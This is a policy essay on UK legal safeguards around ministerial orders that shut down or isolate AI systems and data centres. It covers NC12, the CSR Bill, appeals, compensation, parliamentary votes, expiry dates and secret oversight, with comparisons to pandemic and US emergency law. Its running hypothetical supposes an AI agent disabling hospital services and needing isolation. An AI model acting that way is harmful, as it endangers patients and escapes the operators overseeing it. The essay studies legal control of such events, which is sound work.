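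The Home Office had a serious reason for wanting access, because police and intelligence agencies cannot read strongly encrypted files even with a warrant for a dangerous suspect. Security researchers replied that criminals could also exploit any access Apple built for the Home Office. A commissioner could weigh those arguments in private, but would give the minister's judgment considerable weight under judicial review principles. The commissioner also could not control the response of Apple, which withdrew the feature and left law-abiding British users with weaker protection. An AI developer ordered to change its model might likewise withdraw it from Britain, and a judge could not prevent this.

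American pressure probably did more than the tribunal to narrow the order. Most companies lack that kind of political backing, so the tribunal's insistence on making the existence of the case public may be the more useful precedent for them. A small developer cannot attract political support against an order that nobody knows about.

### NC12 and the operator that obeys

NC12 has no double lock, and its right to apply to the High Court does not clearly cover the shutdown direction itself. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) grants this right only "where powers under subsection (6) are exercised". Subsection (6) contains the enforcement powers, while the shutdown power is in subsection (1).

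An operator that obeys the original direction can therefore seek only judicial review, and would probably have to bear its own losses even if the direction proved mistaken. If it resists, and ministers use the enforcement powers to switch the system off, it can ask the High Court to cancel the requirements and award compensation. Resisting might be a crime if the regulations required obedience, but a company that expected to lose tens of millions of pounds could be tempted to resist. An emergency law should not reward hesitation in this way, and adding the words "subsection (1) or" to subsection (7) would largely solve the problem.

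The High Court provision has other gaps. It lets the court make "any order it thinks fit", but does not specify whether the judge should decide the merits afresh or defer to the minister. It sets no deadline for a hearing. The right to apply belongs to "the operator or provider", which appears to leave out the payment firms that share the building. The court can also impose extra requirements, so an operator that applied for relief could end up worse off.

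A supplier that lost a hospital's business because of a secret vendor-related direction could in principle seek judicial review, but only if it found out why the hospital had left.

### A merits appeal against penalties

The CSR Bill's national security directions also raised a question about appeals. If the enforcement authority believes a company has disobeyed a direction, it can issue a notice setting out what the company must do and the penalty it faces. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 48* records a minister stating maximum penalties of £10 million or £50,000 a day, which appear to apply to some breaches. If the government stands by its notice, it issues a "confirmation decision".

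The House of Lords Constitution Committee, in a report of 1 July 2026, recommended a right of appeal on the merits against these decisions and penalties. Clement-Jones then tabled an amendment to provide one. The amendment, as published by UK Parliament, would have given companies 28 days to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a senior court for disputes with public bodies. The tribunal could have cancelled the penalty or replaced the minister's decision with its own, and the company would not have had to pay during the appeal. The amendment also provided for closed hearings and for someone to represent the company excluded from them.

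Its most important line required the tribunal to decide "on the merits" and not on the principles of judicial review. Begum's case shows why a drafter might spell that out, since a right of appeal does not guarantee a fresh decision. She had a statutory right of appeal to a specialist commission, but the Supreme Court held that the commission could not simply replace the home secretary's assessment of national security with its own.

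Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied to the committee on 20 October. According to Parliament's list of the committee's publications on the Bill, the chair, Lord Strathclyde, wrote back two days later and Lloyd answered on 30 October, almost four months after the report. The Bill has still not become law.

Even if Parliament adopted the appeal in full, it would cover only the penalty for disobeying a direction. A data centre directed to disconnect a customer would have to refuse, wait for a penalty and then appeal. The tribunal might let it argue that the direction was unlawful, but probably not that the minister should have chosen a milder measure. The National Security and Investment Act similarly provides an appeal against fines, but a company that objects to a forced sale must seek judicial review, normally within 28 days.

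Companies have more protection under routine regulation. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 22*, Narayan explains that the Bill adapts the existing enforcement and appeals system to cover data centres. An operator could therefore have a dedicated right of appeal in disputes over its ordinary security duties, but not against a ministerial direction that could cost it far more.

The usual explanation is that judges should not run national security policy. A full appeal would be no use in the first six hours of the hospital case, but it would be valuable the following week, when the agent was gone and the minister still wanted the machines offline. By then a tribunal could hear engineers from both sides and decide what was safe to reconnect. In the pretext case, a tribunal that decided the facts for itself would be the company's best chance of showing that there had never been a threat, provided Parliament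 required a hearing within days. Without that deadline, the appeal would not succeed until the next government was in office.

### Compensation and the right to property

Making the government pay for the damage is another way to discipline ministers. An English court that quashes an order does not normally award damages just because the order was unlawful. The company must also prove, for example, a breach of its Convention rights or misfeasance in public office, which means that an official knowingly or recklessly abused a power and caused harm. Misfeasance covers exactly the case of a minister who uses the power on a pretext, but it is very hard to prove.

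Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects property, including a company's. Judges distinguish between taking property and controlling how its owner uses it. A government that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. If it only controls the use, it may not have to pay, so long as the owner does not bear an excessive burden. A court would probably treat a two-day shutdown of a data centre as control, but a shutdown with no end date would look more like a taking the longer it lasted.

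Owners may receive no compensation even when the government takes their property. After the government nationalised Northern Rock in 2008, Parliament told the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support. On that assumption, the shares were worthless. The shareholders lost in the English courts and then in the European Court of Human Rights, which gave the government wide latitude in a financial crisis.

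During the Second World War, British forces destroyed Burmah Oil's installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese. In 1964 the Law Lords held that the Crown owed the company compensation even though the destruction had been lawful. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which cancelled the right retrospectively. A company that relies on the courts for compensation can therefore lose it to later legislation if the government considers the amount too high. A statutory right with a clear formula would be more dependable, though Parliament could repeal that too.

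NC12 at least lists compensation among the orders the High Court can make, but the government's vendor-related amendments provide none for a supplier that loses its customers.

A right to compensation could also deter ministers from using the power. The minister in the hospital case has six hours and may be worrying about claims from every payment firm in the building. Compensation could be limited to losses that a milder order would have avoided, with full payment if the emergency turned out to be false. This would keep down the cost of a justified order and give the minister a financial reason to isolate one system before closing the building.

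It would do less to restrain a minister acting on a pretext, because such a minister wants the service offline for only a few days and would not personally pay the bill.

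## Control by Parliament and expiry dates

A judge who considers a shutdown order lawful but unwise must usually let it stand. MPs and peers can object to an order because they think it is unwise, if the Act gives them the chance. An Act can require ministers to tell Parliament about an order, hold a debate on it, win a vote, or seek fresh approval whenever the order expires.

| Control | If MPs dislike the order | Timing in the hospital case |
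|---|---|---|
| **Being told** | They can ask questions and complain | Possible within the six hours |
| **Debating** | The minister has to defend the order, which stays in force | The next day at the earliest |
| **Voting** | The order ends, or the regulations behind it do | The next day at the earliest |
| **Having to renew** | The order ends on a fixed date unless they extend it | Days or weeks later |

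In the hospital case, the minister could telephone the chair of a Commons committee while officials were still drafting the order, but there would be no time for a debate or a vote. Even when the government recalled Parliament exceptionally quickly over British Steel, MPs had about a day's notice. An Act that required MPs to approve the order first would leave the agent running in the hospitals overnight.

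During an election campaign there are no MPs to tell. In 2024 the old Parliament ended on 30 May and the new one first met on 9 July. An expiry date still works in that gap, because an order can run out without Parliament sitting or voting. In the pretext case, an order would probably not keep the service offline until polling day if it lapsed after 72 hours and only a judge could renew it before the new Parliament met.

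### NC12 and the urgent procedure

*Alex Sobel's amendment* (NC12), published by the UK Parliament, would give MPs a report within seven days and a debate, but no vote. A minister's direction to shut down a data centre would have no end date, and MPs who thought it a mistake could only criticise it or bring down the government. If the minister gave the direction during an election campaign, there would be no Parliament to receive the report, and NC12 makes no provision for that.

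The government's amendments to the CSR Bill give Parliament votes on regulations but not on individual directions. Both Houses must approve any scheme obliging companies to refer certain purchases to ministers. Regulations that set out which companies can receive directions also normally need the approval of both Houses before they take effect. In a memorandum of 24 August, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport argued that full debate would ensure ministers used the power "proportionately and effectively". But if Parliament approved regulations in January covering large cloud companies, a minister could give one of those companies a direction in June without another vote.

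The text in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) also contains an urgent procedure. A minister who considers it necessary "by reason of urgency" can make the regulations at once, and they lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. The department's memorandum justified this by describing a national security emergency with fast-emerging intelligence. But the amendment requires only urgency, so a minister who had simply delayed might be able to use the procedure.

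If the regulations lapse, everything done under them remains valid, and the minister can make new ones. Suppose that in the hospital case the minister makes regulations naming the data centre's owner at noon, and an hour later directs it to isolate the agent. If the Commons refused to approve the regulations a month later, the direction would probably stand, and the minister could name the same company again the next day.

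Past acts should be protected because a data centre that obeyed a direction might otherwise find that it had cut off its customers without legal authority. But the amendment could protect those acts and still end any direction that remained in force. It could also bar the minister from remaking rejected regulations without approval in advance.

In July, the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks how much power each Bill gives ministers, covered the CSR Bill in its *7th Report* (2026). Two of its recommendations concerned Henry VIII powers, which let ministers amend the Act by regulations. One power would let ministers change the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny that a code of practice must go through. The other would let them change what the government must cover in its regular reports on how the legislation is working. Clement-Jones tabled amendments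 to remove both powers. The committee was right to pick these out, because a minister who can rewrite the rules on scrutiny can weaken it without asking Parliament for a new Act.

The committee reported a month before ministers tabled the vendor-related directions, so its report could not have considered them. The October clause on AI came even later, and Smith expected Parliament to have only one day to examine it.

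NC12 has a related weakness, because it makes it a crime to breach requirements that ministers would write later, in regulations. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise growing use of ‘Henry VIII’ powers by successive governments*, the Lords Constitution Committee has criticised governments for seeking broad delegated powers to create criminal offences. Sobel could meet that objection by putting the main duties, such as installing isolation equipment, in the Act itself.

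### What Parliament controlled during the pandemic

Most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 were due to expire after two years, and every six months the Commons had to vote on whether to keep them. The government had proposed only the two-year limit and added the votes under pressure from MPs.

MPs renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, then agreed to a third renewal without a vote that October. Most of the remaining powers ended on schedule in March 2022. Ministers used an exception in the Act to keep a few, including some on court hearings, for up to six more months.

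These votes had less effect than they appeared to. Ministers had imposed the lockdowns under the Public Health Act of 1984, so a defeat on the Coronavirus Act would have left the lockdown rules in place. The Coronavirus Act also gave police powers over potentially infectious people. By May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service had reviewed 44 charges under that Act and found them all wrong. MPs renewed the Act twice with those powers still in it, because they had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a package. A renewal vote on an AI power should let MPs decide on each part separately, so that they could, for example, end the power to close a building but keep the power to isolate a system.

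Parliament had even less control over the lockdown regulations. The first regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, the day after MPs left for their Easter break, and the Commons did not approve them until 4 May. By then ministers had amended them. Acting before a vote was defensible in March, when infections were doubling every few days.

Using urgency to avoid a prior vote was harder to defend in July. On the 14th, ministers announced that people in England would have to wear face coverings in shops from the 24th. They made the regulations on the 23rd, just after the Commons had left for the summer. MPs could have debated the rule between the announcement and the recess, but ministers treated it as too urgent to wait for a vote.

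By early 2022 the government had laid about 580 statutory instruments related to the pandemic, according to the Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament. More than 100 took effect before Parliament had approved them, and Parliament rejected none of the 580.

In September 2020 the Speaker of the Commons, Lindsay Hoyle, accused the government of "total disregard" for the House. Ministers then promised that, wherever possible, MPs would vote before significant national restrictions took effect. MPs voted on the second English lockdown the day before it began in November, but the third began hours before they voted on it in January.

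The Lords Constitution Committee concluded in June 2021 that parliamentary oversight of pandemic decisions had been extremely limited. It recommended short expiry dates for emergency regulations made without prior approval. That November two more Lords committees, including the one on delegated powers, published *Democracy Denied?* and *Government by Diktat*, which argued that the pandemic had worsened a long-running shift of power from Parliament to ministers.

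But a government can win a vote and still be constrained by it. In December 2021 the Commons approved Covid passes for nightclubs and large events by 369 votes to 126, with Labour's support. About 100 Conservative MPs voted against. Boris Johnson would have found it difficult to ask those MPs to support tougher restrictions, and he introduced none in England that winter. The spread of a milder variant also made such restrictions less necessary.

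### Why American emergencies last for decades

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still legally in force, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. Together they gave the president access to about 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could end it sooner by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's consent, and each house had to consider doing so every six months.

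The Supreme Court removed the most important part of this scheme in 1983. Immigration authorities had agreed not to deport Jagdish Chadha, a former student, but the House of Representatives overruled them with a "legislative veto". In *INS v Chadha* the court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president, who can veto it. The same rule invalidated Congress's power to end emergencies by its own vote.

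In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to comply with the Supreme Court's ruling in INS v. Chadha. Since then, legislators who want to end an emergency have needed either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An override requires a two-thirds majority in both houses, which is almost impossible to reach.

Presidents can renew an emergency by issuing a short notice, and they usually do. The emergency Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979, when Iranian students were holding American diplomats hostage, was still in force more than 45 years later. Most long-running emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or individuals that few members of Congress want to end. A long emergency is therefore not proof of abuse, but nobody outside the White House has had to confirm that it is still needed.

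### The ruling on tariffs

Many of these emergencies rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block transactions and "regulate" imports in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In 2025 Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world, citing drug trafficking and America's trade deficits as the emergencies.

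The Senate voted several times that year to end some of these emergencies. The National Emergencies Act sets a deadline for votes on such proposals, but Republican leaders in the House prevented the deadline from arriving by passing rules under which the days of the session did not count toward it.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v Trump*, that the 1977 Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them, which the constitution gives to Congress. The dissenters replied that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating trade. The majority did not decide whether the emergencies were genuine.

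The limit on the measure therefore worked where both the trigger and Congress's power to end the emergency had failed, but it took about a year, during which importers paid well over $100 billion. An AI Act with a closed list of measures would raise a similar question, which a judge could decide without seeing secret intelligence.

On the day of the ruling, Trump replaced some of the tariffs using section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, a narrower power than the one he had lost. Section 122 caps a general import surcharge at 15% and ends it after 150 days unless Congress votes to extend it.

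### What happens when legislators do nothing

An emergency can continue unless legislators vote to end it, or end unless they vote to continue it. The two rules can give opposite results even when every legislator has the same opinion.

In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to spend military money on a wall along the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued, because he needed the support of only 34 senators, or 146 representatives, to prevent an override. If the law had required Congress to approve the emergency, the same majorities would have ended it.

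The leaders of the House could also protect the tariffs by preventing a vote, whereas this would have ended the tariffs if they had needed Congress's approval to continue. The Republican senator Mike Lee proposed such an approval rule in 2019, under which emergencies would have lapsed after 30 days unless Congress approved them, but the full Senate never voted on it.

| Power | If legislators do nothing |
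|---|---|
| **NC12** | The shutdown continues |
| **CSR Bill, urgent procedure** | The regulations lapse after 28 days, but acts already done stand |
| **Coronavirus Act 2020** | The main powers continue until the two-year limit |
| **National Emergencies Act** | The emergency continues for as long as the president renews it |
| **Section 122 of the Trade Act** | The tariffs end after 150 days |

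The difference between letting legislators annul regulations and requiring them to give approval is smaller in Britain, where no president can veto the result and the government normally controls a majority in the Commons. It still matters because the government also controls most of the timetable, so MPs who want to annul regulations may never get time to debate them. A minister who needs approval has to find the time, explain the order and persuade backbenchers to vote for it.

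Automatic expiry could also end a justified order by accident. If the agent in the hospital case were still active on the last day and Parliament could not meet, the data centre might be free to reconnect it. In that situation, the law could allow a judge to extend the order by a few days at most.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, a 2004 article written after the September 11 attacks, Ackerman proposed letting the government use emergency powers on its own for a week or two at most. It would then need a simple majority of legislators to continue for two months, 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on. He wanted the rising threshold to stop governments from turning emergency powers into a normal way of ruling.

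The House of Commons has 650 members, and Labour won 411 seats in 2024. If every MP voted, and all the Labour members supported the government, the numbers would be:

| Vote | Share needed | Votes needed | Votes needed from other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | More than 50% | 326 | None |
| First renewal | 60% | 390 | None |
| Second renewal | 70% | 455 | 44 |
| Later renewals | 80% | 520 | 109 |

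Even a government with a very large majority would need help from its opponents after about four months. For AI the periods should be much shorter, perhaps a week each. The minister in the hospital case could then keep the agent's machines isolated for two weeks with the governing party's votes alone, but would have to persuade some of the opposition to keep them isolated for a third.

One objection is that, at the 80% stage, a minority of 131 MPs could end an order that was still needed, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. Ackerman accepts that risk because the government would by then have had months to pass an ordinary law. This reply is reasonable for detention powers, but weaker for an AI system that remains dangerous, unless Parliament has also created a routine process for deciding whether to reconnect it.

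Large majorities are also easy to get when people are frightened. In March 2021, a year after passing the Coronavirus Act, the Commons renewed it with 86% of the votes cast, which would have met Ackerman's highest threshold. David Cole, an American constitutional lawyer, criticised Ackerman's plan when it was proposed for trusting politicians too much and courts too little. A small developer with little support in Parliament would have reason to share that concern.

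Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, first by a majority of its members and after that by 60%. When the Covid-19 pandemic arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary Act, and a minister extended it month by month for two years. Requiring larger majorities for later extensions, like the limits in Britain's 2004 Act, will achieve little if the government can issue the same order under a statute with weaker safeguards.

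In Britain, a government could also use a simple majority to repeal the requirement for rising majorities, because one Parliament cannot bind the next, though it would have to do so openly. Rising majorities would be most useful against repeated renewals, such as those that kept American coal plants open, and least useful when a minister invokes the power on a pretext and needs it for only a few weeks.

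### Scrutiny in secret

MPs cannot debate an order they do not know about. In February 2026, during the committee stage of the CSR Bill, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could examine directions that ministers had redacted for national security. The minister said yes, but was less definite in a letter nine days later, quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026). The minister wrote that ministers would normally lay directions before Parliament and that other options "could be used" where they could not, and suggested private reading rooms or briefings for shadow ministers.

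A shadow minister who read a secret direction could not tell colleagues what was in it and would have no staff to check the government's claims. Ministers would also decide when to offer a briefing.

The Intelligence and Security Committee is better equipped because its nine members, drawn from both Houses, can take evidence in secret and question the heads of the intelligence agencies. It could compare the secret reasons for an AI order with what ministers had told the public, and ask GCHQ whether it had advised a shutdown.

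However, the committee normally examines operations only after they end, and the prime minister can have sensitive passages removed from its reports. In October 2019 it sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in British politics. He did not clear it for publication before the December election, and the public did not see it until July 2020. A committee that needs the prime minister's permission to publish could not protect voters in the pretext case.

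The committee has also complained that its staff belong to the Cabinet Office, part of the government it oversees. That problem could get worse under the CSR Bill if the Cabinet Office is one of the departments giving directions. According to the department's memorandum, the government had not yet decided whether it would be.

An AI Act could require ministers to send the committee every secret order within 24 hours. It could also let the committee announce, without anyone's permission, that it had seen an order and doubted the reasons for it, but nothing more. That would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. During an election campaign, when the committee does not exist, a judge or an independent reviewer would have to receive the orders instead.

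### Independent reviewers and inquiries

Britain already has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a security-cleared lawyer from outside government who reads secret files and reports on how officials use their powers. The reviewer cannot cancel an order but can show Parliament patterns that no single case would reveal. A similar reviewer for AI could discover, for example, that ministers had issued five secret directions against one developer and none against its rivals.

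The reviewer's recommendations have sometimes changed the law. David Anderson, the reviewer from 2011 to 2017, recommended in 2015 that judges should authorise surveillance warrants, but the government opted for the double lock instead. Ministers did not accept his argument that the legal definition of terrorism was too broad. The home secretary appoints the reviewer, so an AI version would be more independent if Parliament had to confirm the appointment.

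An inquiry can examine one emergency in more depth. After an emergency ends, Canada's government must set up an inquiry, like the one Rouleau led, within 60 days, and the report must reach Parliament within 360 days. In Britain, ministers usually decide whether to hold an inquiry, when it starts and what it covers. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on the March 2020 lockdown in November 2025, when three new prime ministers had taken office since the decision.

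A compulsory inquiry could make a minister more careful, since someone will eventually read the messages sent while the decision was being made. It could also make a minister reluctant to act. A short report from the reviewer would be enough after an order that isolated a few machines for a day, while closing a whole data centre would justify a full public inquiry.

Another drawback of the Canadian rule is that it requires an inquiry only if the government uses its powers. In the hospital case, a minister would face an inquiry for isolating the agent but might avoid one by doing nothing as the hospitals failed. An AI law could remove that incentive by requiring an inquiry whenever an AI system disabled an essential service on a large scale, whether or not the minister had given an order.
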